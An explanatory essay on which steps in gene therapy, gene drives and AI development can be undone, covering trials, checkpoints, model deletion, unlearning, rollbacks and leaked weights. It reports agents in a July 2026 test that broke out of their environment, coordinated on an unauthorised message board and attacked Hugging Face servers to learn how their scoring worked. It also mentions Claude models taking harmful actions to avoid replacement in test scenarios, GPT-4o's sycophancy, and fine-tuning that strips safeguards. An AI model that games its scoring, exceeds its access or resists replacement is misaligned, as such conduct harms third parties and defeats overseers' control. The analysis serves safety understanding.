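The effect was fast and large, but it was seen in only four patients. The switch may have left up to a tenth of the cells alive. That was few enough to end an immune attack, but a cancer can grow back from a few surviving cells. This type of switch also works only if the patient can do without the treated cells.

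Other switches act on the inserted gene without killing the cell. In one pilot study that Kaemmerer describes, researchers gave a sheep a gene with a cutting site at each end. They later delivered an enzyme that cut the gene out, and the protein it produced returned to its earlier level. Another design is meant to keep the gene active only while the patient takes a pill, so that stopping the pill stops the treatment. In the designs available when Kaemmerer wrote, the gene stayed slightly active without the pill, and the pill had side effects. Because a switch is itself a treatment, researchers have to show that it is safe before they can rely on it to make the original treatment safer.

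### Nex-z: a pause after 450 doses

Intellia Therapeutics is developing a gene-editing drug called nex-z for transthyretin amyloidosis, a disease in which a protein from the liver misfolds and clumps in the heart and nerves. Nex-z uses CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable the gene for this protein in liver cells. Each patient receives a single infusion, and the effect may last for life. Doctors cannot stop the effect by switching off an inserted gene, because nex-z doesn't insert one. Killing the edited cells would be worse than most side effects, because the drug has to edit a large share of the liver's cells to work.

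The first sign of trouble came in 2022, when a patient's liver enzymes rose sharply during the first human trial. Such a rise suggests that liver cells are dying and releasing their contents into the blood. BioSpace's *Intellia Pauses Phase III ATTR Trials for CRISPR Gene Therapy* reports that the levels returned to normal after 28 days without treatment. Intellia responded to the rise by adding a lower dose to the trial.

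By 2025 Intellia was running two large trials, MAGNITUDE for patients with heart disease and the smaller MAGNITUDE-2 for patients with nerve damage. In May it disclosed that a MAGNITUDE patient's liver enzymes had reached Grade 4, the most serious level short of death. The patient had no symptoms, and Fierce Biotech's *Intellia's stock sinks on gene therapy patient's raised enzyme levels* says the levels were already falling without treatment. More than 200 people had received nex-z in MAGNITUDE, and Intellia kept the trial going and monitored the patients.

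On September 30, another MAGNITUDE patient received nex-z. On October 24, doctors reported that this patient had Grade 4 liver enzyme elevations and raised bilirubin, a waste product that a healthy liver clears from the blood. The combination is more alarming than high enzymes alone because it suggests that the liver is no longer functioning properly. These results met the conditions for a pause that the company had written into the trial's protocol. Intellia Therapeutics (2025) announced on October 27 that it had stopped dosing and screening patients in both trials, and two days later the FDA imposed a formal hold. The patient died on November 5.

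So the stopping rule worked as written, but how much it could achieve depended on how many people had already received the drug, which Intellia estimated at more than 450. The company's figures show roughly how fast the trial was recruiting. BioPharma Dive gives 365 recruits at the end of May, and there were more than 650 by late October, an increase of nearly two a day. Two in three received nex-z and the rest a placebo. At that rate, about 30 other people would have received the drug in the 24 days between the patient's infusion and the report of liver injury, and about 190 between the May disclosure and the October pause.

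Intellia had weak evidence of a serious danger in May, from one patient who had no symptoms and whose enzymes were falling. A trial that stopped for every such result would rarely finish, but the case for stopping early is stronger when a treatment can't be withdrawn. If the treatment had been a daily pill, the company could have continued, learned more and taken all 190 people off it in October.

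The rarity of the reaction also helps to explain why the earlier stages had not settled the question. In early November, Intellia Therapeutics (2025) reported Grade 4 enzyme levels in less than 1 percent of all MAGNITUDE participants, a third of whom received a placebo. Six cases among 650 participants would fit that figure, and if all six were among the roughly 430 who received nex-z, the rate among treated patients would be 1.4 percent. A reaction that affects one patient in 100 has a 70 percent chance of not appearing in a group of 36. Staged trials enrol most of their patients in the last stage, so they tend to find rare injuries only after hundreds of people have had the treatment.

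The cause of the patient's death is less clear. Fierce Biotech's *After patient death, FDA lifts hold on 1 of 2 late-stage trials* reports the cause as septic shock, a collapse of the circulation caused by infection. According to Clinical Trials Arena (2026), Intellia's chief executive, John Leonard, told investors in January that surgeons had found an ulcer and a perforation in the patient's abdomen, that sepsis followed, and that the company did not believe the death was related to liver failure. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it has also said that nex-z probably caused the liver injury that led to the pause.

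The FDA lifted the hold on MAGNITUDE-2 in January 2026 and the one on MAGNITUDE in early March. Under the new rules, which Intellia Therapeutics (2026) set out in March, doctors test the liver more closely after the infusion and have guidance on giving a short course of steroids if liver enzymes rise. Doctors in haemophilia gene-therapy trials had already given steroids when liver enzymes rose. The trials exclude people with certain liver abnormalities, and MAGNITUDE also excludes those with very weak hearts or recently unstable heart disease. By the summer of 2026, Intellia was enrolling patients in both trials again and expected to finish enrolment in MAGNITUDE-2 by the end of the year (Intellia Therapeutics, 2026).

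The pause mainly protected people who had not yet had the drug. About 550 of MAGNITUDE's roughly 1,200 planned places were still open, and about 370 of the people filling them would receive nex-z. They now get closer monitoring, and those at highest risk don't get the drug at all. The pause did nothing for people already treated, because they had no further doses to miss. But Intellia also ordered extra blood tests at all its sites in the weeks after dosing, which could help them. By the same arithmetic as before, roughly 35 people had received nex-z in the four weeks before the pause and might still have been in the dangerous period. Doctors can treat an inflamed liver, and in most of the known cases it seems to have recovered, but the gene edit is permanent.

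Other drugs lower the same protein without changing the gene. Amvuttra, injected every three months, blocks the gene's instructions before the liver can act on them, and the effect wears off if the patient stops. Thousands of patients have taken such drugs, so doctors already know a good deal about living with very little of this protein. Testing a temporary version of an effect before a permanent one seems sensible in general. But it could not have revealed the liver injury if that came from the editing or the delivery of nex-z rather than the loss of the protein.

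### Gene drives: a release that keeps growing

Stopping a gene-therapy trial nearly always keeps it from affecting more people, however badly it has gone. Some of the viruses used to deliver the therapy can pass to people close to the patient, but developers normally disable them so that they can't multiply. A gene drive, by contrast, is a genetic change that researchers design to spread through a wild population.

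Normally a parent passes each of its gene variants to about half of its offspring. A mosquito with one copy of a CRISPR gene drive passes it to nearly all of them. In the cells that produce eggs or sperm, the drive cuts the matching place on the partner chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive from the intact chromosome. Researchers hope to use drives to fight malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year. A drive could make mosquitoes unable to carry the parasite, or make females infertile so that the population collapses. In 2018, Kyrou and colleagues used female infertility to eliminate caged populations of a major malaria mosquito within 7 to 11 generations.

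Suppose the copying always works, the drive does its carriers no harm, and the insects mate at random. Let $q$ be the share of chromosomes that carry the drive. Only an insect with no drive on either chromosome can pass on a chromosome without it, and a share $(1-q)^2$ of insects are like that. The share without the drive is therefore squared in every generation, and after $n$ generations it is

$$(1-q_0)^{2^n},$$

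where $q_0$ is the share at release. If the drive starts on 1 percent of chromosomes, it is on 72 percent after seven generations and 99 percent after nine. If researchers release a tenth as many insects, the drive reaches the same levels three or four generations later. For a mosquito that breeds about once a month, this is a delay of a few months.

A smaller first step normally limits the damage if something goes wrong. If the first group in a trial has three patients, a bad dose harms at most three people, provided the doctors then stop. With a gene drive of this type, the size of the first release mostly affects how long the drive takes to spread everywhere. Dosing a patient and releasing a drive are both irreversible, but the harm from dosing is confined to people whom the researchers chose and who gave their consent. A drive can spread to places where nobody agreed to it, and so can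 a published model file, because anyone who has the file can pass it on. Staging can limit the harm from an irreversible step if its effects are confined, but if they spread, the important decision comes before the first release.

Real drives work less perfectly than in the formula, because some cuts heal in a way that the drive no longer recognises, which makes the insect's descendants resistant. Noble and colleagues (2018) modelled this resistance in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive in wild populations*. In their models, resistance kept drives from taking over completely, but even the least effective drives often invaded the local population after a small release, then spread to other populations through very occasional migrants. They warn that a drive released in a supposedly contained field trial could spread in the same way, and conclude that such drives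 suit goals like malaria control, where the aim is to change the species everywhere.

Official testing plans resemble clinical trials, which is awkward when a treatment cannot be withdrawn. *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), a report by the US National Academies, recommends starting with preparation and laboratory work, moving to field-based research and then staged environmental releases, and finally monitoring the results. At the time, the Academies found too little evidence to support releasing any gene drive, but they endorsed laboratory research and tightly controlled field trials. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes has four similar phases, from laboratory cages through confined trials and increasingly large open releases to long-term surveillance, with a decision between phases about whether to continue.

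For a mosquito that cannot spread its modification, these phases work much as they do for a drug. A small trial of a self-sustaining gene drive may stay small only as long as the insects stay where researchers put them. An isolated island would help, but boats and storms carry mosquitoes. Researchers can use laboratory cages to test whether a drive works and how quickly resistance appears, but not how an ecosystem responds. A field trial would provide the most useful evidence, but the drive might spread from it as widely as from a full release.

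### Drives with limits

Researchers have tried to restore the earlier stages by designing drives that stop on their own. Noble and colleagues proposed a daisy-chain drive, whose parts sit at different places in the genome. Part C helps part B spread, and B helps A, which carries the useful change. Nothing helps C, so it passes to only half the offspring and gradually disappears. B then loses its advantage, followed by A. Designers can set the chain's length according to how far they want the change to spread. But a rare mutation could turn one part into a self-sustaining drive.

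Another approach uses drives that spread only above a certain frequency and die out below it. Call that threshold $t$. To start the drive in a wild population of $N$ insects, researchers must release more than

$$N \cdot \frac{t}{1-t}$$

carriers. To get rid of it after it has taken over, they must release enough wild insects to push it back below the threshold, which takes more than

$$N \cdot \frac{1-t}{t}.$$

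This assumes that released insects survive and mate as well as those already in the population. With a threshold of one half, starting the drive and undoing it each take about as many insects as the population already contains. With a threshold of one fifth, starting it takes a release a quarter the size of the population, and undoing it takes a release four times the size. The two ratios always multiply to one, so if a drive takes a tenth as many insects to start, it takes ten times as many to remove. As the threshold approaches zero, a handful of insects can start a drive that no release of wild insects can remove.

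For drives without a threshold, some scientists have proposed a reversal drive, a second drive that spreads through the population and overwrites the first. This worked in laboratory yeast. But even a perfect reversal drive would not restore the original population, because it would leave its own genetic machinery in every insect. It would also have to catch up with a drive that had a head start, and it could not bring back a population that had already collapsed. Vella and colleagues modelled several such countermeasures in 2017 and found that some could leave both drives and wild insects coexisting, or rising and falling in cycles. A simpler countermeasure blocks the CRISPR protein. Taxiarchi and colleagues showed in 2021 that mosquitoes carrying such a blocker could stop a drive from wiping out a caged population. This is only a first test, because a cage holds a few hundred insects that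 all meet each other.

As of late 2025, nobody was known to have released an engineered gene drive into the wild. The closest attempts used modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. Target Malaria, an international research group, released several thousand sterile males in a village in Burkina Faso in 2019. In August 2025, as a next step, it released fertile males that father mostly sons in another village. These males pass on their modification by ordinary inheritance, so it should fade over the generations. Eleven days after that release, the government ordered the whole project to stop. If the mosquitoes had carried a self-sustaining drive, it would probably have kept spreading despite the order.

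## Which steps in building and deploying an AI model can be undone?

Unlike a gene drive, a trained model doesn't normally spread by itself. Somebody has to copy the file, and the leading American companies keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control. As long as they do, they can switch a model off, replace it with an older one or erase it. But by the time they want to, people may already rely on the model, or it may have done damage on other people's computers.

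### Stopping a training run and erasing the result

A training run is the easiest step to undo. The computers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. If something goes wrong, the developer can stop the run and restart from an earlier checkpoint, losing only the work done since. Engineers do this often because hardware fails frequently. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model.

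The developer can also erase the finished weights, and American regulators have made companies do it. One was Everalbum, a Californian company that ran a photo-storage app called Ever. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, Everalbum took millions of faces from its users' photos, combined them with public pictures, and used them to develop facial recognition that it sold to businesses. For part of that time, it told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they switched it on. It also kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, after promising to delete them.

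The FTC (2021) finalized its settlement with Everalbum in May. The company had to delete those people's photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had computed without users' consent, and any model it had developed with users' pictures. Deleting only the photos would have let it keep the models it wanted them for. It had 90 days to delete the models and confirm this in a sworn statement. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* adds that the company owed the FTC a compliance report after a year. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the deletion of models an "important course correction", according to the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication. Earlier settlements had let companies keep what they had built from improperly obtained data.

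In March 2022, the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC said the company had collected children's data without proper parental permission. WW paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data.

These orders show that erasing a model is a workable remedy when one company holds it. They don't undo decisions that customers have already made with the model, and the staff keep their know-how, so they can train a new one on data they have permission to use. The company also has to find every copy. Suppose it has 20 copies of the weights, counting backups, and an independent 99 percent chance of finding each one. It then finds them all with probability $0.99^{20}$, or 82 percent. With 100 copies, the figure is 37 percent. No inspector can confirm from a company's computers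 that the last copy is gone, which is presumably why the FTC asked for an oath.

### Why a developer might keep the weights

Erasing a model cannot be undone. The developer could repeat the training, but would have to pay the full cost again and would probably get a slightly different model, because of small differences in how thousands of chips carry out the arithmetic.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every model it has released, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Some of its reasons are practical: some users value a particular old model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Another reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other way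 to object, and Anthropic hopes that gentler retirements will give models less cause to do this. Its most speculative reason is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

Storing a retired model costs very little, but offering it to the public costs far more. Anthropic says this cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models offered, so it still withdraws models. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through what Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* calls a full retirement process. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

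As long as a model's weights are kept, they can be stolen, and a 1 percent chance of theft each year would add up to 26 percent over 30 years. The theft of an old chatbot would hardly matter, since freely available models will have overtaken it long before then. Theft matters much more for a model that could help someone make a weapon, at least until such help is easy to find elsewhere. Anthropic's published commitment to keep weights makes no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous.

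### Removing part of what a model has learned

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of specific training data from a model while keeping the rest of what it learned. Deleting a whole language model would be drastic if only a small part of its training data were the problem. The model may have cost more than $100 million and learned from trillions of words, of which a few thousand are someone's medical records or advice on growing a pathogen.

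Computer scientists have a strict standard for success, which is that the result should be indistinguishable from a model that never saw the data. Write $A(D)$ for the model that a training procedure $A$ produces from data $D$, and $F$ for the part to forget. Training involves some randomness, so $A(D)$ can come out in many slightly different ways. An unlearning procedure $U$ is exact if

$$U(A(D), F) \quad \text{and} \quad A(D \setminus F)$$

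have the same probability distribution, where $D \setminus F$ is the data without the part to forget.

Retraining from scratch without $F$ always meets this standard, but it takes as much computation as the original run. In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less. They split the data into several parts, trained a separate model on each and combined the models' answers, so they had to retrain only one model to remove a record. Developers don't build leading language models this way, because one large model trained on all the data works much better than many models trained on parts of it.

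For language models, researchers mostly approximate the removal of unwanted knowledge by training the finished model a little further, so that it fails on the unwanted subject but works normally on others. Li and colleagues tested this in 2024 using multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help with weapons. One model's score on the biology questions fell from 64 to 31 percent, when guessing would give 25, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell by only about one point.

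Most of the knowledge that the models seemed to lose through unlearning was probably still in their weights. Deeb and Roger tested this in 2024 by making models unlearn a set of facts, retraining them on some of those facts and then asking about the others, which nobody could infer from the first group. Accuracy on the others returned to 88 percent of its original level. Relearning some of the facts could not have restored the others if unlearning had removed them from the weights.

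Unlearned knowledge can even return by accident. Developers often round a model's weights to run it on cheaper hardware. In another study from 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that models which still had 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget had 83 percent of it after rounding to four bits per weight. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that many of them rounded to the same values as the original weights. Che and colleagues reported in 2025 that 16 steps of further training were enough to undo the best unlearning methods they tested.

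Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model works better than removing it after training. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data, and the resulting models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on such texts. The models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. A developer that discovers the problem after training would also have to start again to use filtering. Lee and colleagues (2025) tested an intermediate option, partly scrambling a copy of an unlearned model and training it on the original's outputs. This made the removal about as durable as retraining on filtered data, with 60 to 80 percent of the computation. Much of their evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks.

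Unlearning is more useful for a hosted model than for one whose weights are public, because people who can only send questions to a model can't retrain it or round its weights. They may still find a wording that draws out some of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

### Rolling back an update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT's users to a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions.

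Late on Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The change quickly softened the behaviour. On Monday, April 28, the company started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Some users had the faulty version for about five days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update, first with automated tests, then in hands-on sessions with expert testers, and then in a trial with a small number of users. The automated tests looked good and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. It had no test for sycophancy. It had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings,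 and people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up. The update was therefore likely to do well in a trial of whether users liked it, because it was sycophantic.

The rollback restored the previous version of the model exactly, whereas a doctor cannot promise to return a patient to exactly the state they were in before treatment. But it could not undo what people had done while the newer version was in use. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at about 500 million people a week that spring. If one in 100,000 of them made a rash decision with the model's encouragement, that would be 5,000 decisions.

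### Withdrawing a model that people rely on

Nobody seems to have campaigned for the return of the April update, but users did campaign for the return of GPT-4o when OpenAI tried to withdraw it altogether a little over three months later.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of 61,846 posts from the protest that followed. Users began protesting within hours, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

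Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts by protesters from the first nine days. About 13 percent described work that depended on the model, and about 27 percent described it as something like a friend. One person who had used it as a partner in a creative business called the sudden loss a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why some people objected but not how many of ChatGPT's users agreed.

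OpenAI had safety reasons for preferring the newer model. Wu notes that the company said GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". In November 2025 a member of its technical staff, who posts as roon, called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped that it would die soon. As a halfway measure, from September that year the company could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. Some users resented this too.

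The final withdrawal has taken much longer than the April rollback. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, puts that at about 100,000 people. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI now plans to end that access for the last general-purpose versions on January 14, 2027, 17 months after the first attempt, though some customers may arrange to keep it longer.

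Supporters of GPT-4o were still asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights in October 2026. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, quotes one who complained that the company considered the model obsolete enough to retire but valuable enough to lock away forever. Publishing the weights would satisfy the campaigners, but OpenAI could not withdraw the model afterwards.

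*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English reactions to the August change, argues that attachment to a model makes it harder to discontinue, so providers may keep old models, including ones with known safety faults, running for longer than is technically sensible. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher who saw the attachment itself as a safety concern, since a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal.

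The GPT-4o case fits this argument fairly well, but it shows only what happens when the danger seems moderate. If OpenAI had found that the model posed an immediate threat, it could have cut everyone off in about a day, as the April rollback showed, and accepted users' anger. Like a reactor's decay heat, the disruption from withdrawing a model probably increases with its time in service, because people build more habits, software and friendships around a model they have used for 451 days than around one they have used for five.

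### Switching off agents after they have acted

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software, can affect the world directly, while a chatbot mostly affects it through the people who read its answers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

To measure how well several models could hack, OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards and placed the agents in what it believed was an isolated environment. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, found that about 1,200 agents had shared an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scoring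 worked.

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also obtained keys to several internal systems and copied some private data into public datasets.

OpenAI noticed the break-in too late to stop any of this by shutting the agents down. Many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and the message board had gone fairly quiet by the end of the next day. Hugging Face closed the security holes itself and announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and the company connected it to the break-in on July 20.

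OpenAI could have acted much sooner. An internal team had noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May. After another alert on June 27, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed several such signs. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The July agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first server to administrator-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's machines, so half an hour would have been quick enough to stop them before they gained that control if the alarm had sounded at the start. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm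 more than a day before the break-in.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the stolen keys and advised its users to change theirs. Once a stolen key has been replaced, it no longer works. But Hugging Face can't undo the exposure of private code and data, because it can't make anyone forget what they have read and can't be sure who downloaded the files while they were public.

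OpenAI had trouble restoring its own systems as well. In early July, it rebuilt a server that the agents had taken over, which incidentally wiped their message board. The agents had made a new one by July 8. OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more frequent during a training run that fed into the research model. Rebuilding the server did not undo that change, because whatever the model had learned was in its weights. On July 19, agents running on a different model regained administrator access using keys that earlier agents had left in storage, which had remained there after those agents were stopped.

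The company then had to secure the model. By July 23 it believed it had shut down everything running on that family of models. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. On July 29 it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family. The company was searching its own machines and had every reason to be thorough, yet it missed a checkpoint at first, so the 99 percent chance per copy in the earlier example may be too high. OpenAI moved the weights it had found to restricted storage and did not report erasing them. Erasing them would have made it harder to study why the model behaved as it did.

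How hard a model is to take back depends at least as much on what it can reach on its own as on how many people have access to it. OpenAI could roll back in a day an update used by hundreds of millions of people, but a model used by only a few of OpenAI's own staff took actions at another company that nobody can fully reverse.

The table compares the stages, and its last row covers weights that have left the developer's control.

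| Stage | Halt further exposure | Restore the earlier state | Contain what has spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Within minutes | Restart from a checkpoint and lose the work since | Usually nothing to contain, unless agents in training get out |
| Finished weights with one custodian | Stop running the model | Erase every copy, or store them and accept the risk of theft | Possible while the custodian knows where all the copies are |
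| Unwanted knowledge in a model | Unlearning can suppress it | Only retraining without the data restores it fully | Fails if outsiders can retrain the model |
| New version of a hosted model | About a day for GPT-4o in April 2025 | Exact, from the stored previous version | Users keep the answers and act on them |
| Hosted model that people rely on | A day if the developer accepts the cost; 17 months planned for GPT-4o | Old models return easily, but users' work and habits may not transfer | Users may have trained other models on its answers |
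| Agents' actions on outside systems | Quick once somebody notices, which took eight days in July 2026 | Victims can rebuild servers and replace keys | Nobody can recall private data that others have copied |
| Published or leaked weights | The developer can close only its own download page | No reliable way | Depends on everyone who has a copy |

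## What happens when copies of the weights leave the developer?

A developer can no longer withdraw a model once somebody else has the weights and enough chips to run them, because it cannot switch off that person's machines. This is true even if only one copy gets out, because whoever has it can make more.

Copying is quick even for a very large model. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and its owner stores each in one byte, half the space assumed earlier. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, which many homes can now buy, sending it takes

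$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits}}{10^{9} \text{ bits per second}} = 8{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 2.2 \text{ hours}.$$

If everyone who has the file sends it to one new person in that time, there will be more than 1,000 copies within a day. A recall that destroyed 99.9 percent of them would leave one, and a day later there could be 1,000 again. A gene drive without a threshold recovers in much the same way, except that a model file spreads only if people want it.

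Running a large model costs much more than storing it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) worked this out in *Beyond Release* for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. At one byte per weight, the model is 405 gigabytes, so it fits on a cheap portable drive and takes 54 minutes to send at one gigabit per second. Running it takes at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of the servers. People can rent such chips by the hour, so the price keeps out casual users more than determined ones. A copy that is too expensive to run this year will still work when chips are cheaper.

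### A leak: LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It offered them only to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, on March 3, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights by BitTorrent, a system in which people downloading a file also pass pieces of it to others. The four models together were about 235 gigabytes, which takes about half an hour to download at one gigabit per second.

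Meta responded with takedown requests. Later that month GitHub, a site where programmers share code, removed a popular download script after Meta complained that it infringed copyright. But the script only fetched the weights from elsewhere, and BitTorrent has no central server whose owner could delete the files. Lawyers also disagreed about whether copyright protects a file of numbers that no person wrote. The requests made the weights a little harder to find and may have discouraged companies from building products on them, but they did not get the copies back. By March 10 the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop.

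Meta had planned to watch how researchers used the models under restricted access before deciding anything further. The leak ended that stage without any decision by Meta. As with GPT-2, the release was irreversible but seems to have done no great harm. In July 2023, Meta itself published the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

### Theft: the Fireworks breaches

Fireworks AI, a Californian company, runs and customises models for more than 10,000 other companies. According to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, Fireworks discovered a break-in on October 6, 2026. The hackers had used stolen internal credentials to reach secrets, such as passwords and access keys, that a few customers had stored with the company. In its first notice, on October 9, Fireworks reported no sign that model data had leaked (杨, 2026,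 *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*).

Two weeks later criminals broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. On October 24 they used that access to run their own program on those machines. Fireworks detected this the same day but did not publish a fuller notice until November 9. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the notice as listing "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" among the things affected for a limited set of accounts.

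The value of an incomplete model depends on what is missing. A checkpoint from late in a training run may be nearly as good as the finished model, while a fragment of a file may not run at all. Many models on such platforms are adapted from ones that anyone can download, so the customers probably lost trade secrets rather than control of a dangerous capability.

The thieves mainly wanted access to hosted models. Fireworks described the attacks as part of a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal such access and resell it. Greig cites researchers at Google who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. A provider can end this kind of theft by revoking the stolen credentials, but it has no similar way to stop someone from using a stolen model file.

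Deleting data does little once someone has copied it. Notion, which makes workplace software, had sent Fireworks transcripts of its users' chats with an AI assistant. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) describes how the company disconnected its systems on November 3 and deleted all its data at Fireworks the next day. It still advises affected customers to treat the data as exposed, because the deletion did not affect any copy the hackers had already taken. Deleting a model's weights would not affect stolen copies either. A secret theft is harder to deal with than a public leak, because the developer may not know it has lost control of the weights.

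### Publication: downloads and derivatives

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast the rollback of GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. It was getting more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, or over 4,000 an hour. Many of those are probably repeat downloads by the same users, so fewer people have a copy. Even so, a developer that finds a serious fault hours after a popular release is already too late to recall the model.

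The developer can still slow the spread of a faulty model after copies of the weights have left its control. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests closing the download page and publishing a safer replacement, so that people lose interest in the faulty version. This should work for most users, who take whatever is convenient, but it will work less well for anyone who wants the old version because of the fault.

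People also modify the models they download and publish the modified versions. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025 (*Beyond the Binary*, 2025). A lawyer might, for example, train an open model further on legal documents and upload the new version for other lawyers. If the original developer later corrects a flaw, the correction reaches a modified version only if whoever maintains that version adopts it.

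Further training, or fine-tuning, can also remove safeguards. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they may supply separate filters that block harmful questions and answers. Anyone who runs the model independently can leave out the filters. Removing the refusals takes fine-tuning, but far less than the original training, because the model already has the knowledge and only has to stop refusing. The UK AI Security Institute found that even methods designed to resist such fine-tuning fail after a few minutes of training on dozens of examples. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident.

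Most people who want a model without safeguards don't have to remove them themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once a skilled team has stripped a model's safeguards and published the result, ordinary users can download and run it. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models have already been stripped in this way, and that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The harm to victims is irreparable, and no developer can stop it by withdrawing the original model.

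A licence can forbid such uses, but enforcing it is harder. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly prohibited.

### How far behind are open models?

The consequences of publishing weights depend heavily on how good the model is. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI found that open models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lag at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, after strong releases from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Casper and colleagues give 6 to 12 months, though they rely on studies from 2024 and 2025. At the end of 2026 the best open models are Chinese and still some months behind the best closed ones.

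Open-weight models can trail closed models by much less on a particular subject than they do on average. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, which scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on a test of practical biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

The lag limits what a developer can achieve by keeping its weights private. If open models are nine months behind on some ability, the developer has roughly nine months in which withdrawing its model would take that ability out of general use. After that, people can download a similar model from somebody else. Nine months may be long enough to fix the software flaws a new model can find, but it is probably too short to build a vaccine factory.

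### Chinese models in American companies

Users' dependence on a model is another obstacle to withdrawing it. In November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, two committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, warned in a joint report that American companies are coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models because these are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, companies that used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory (Smalley, 2026).

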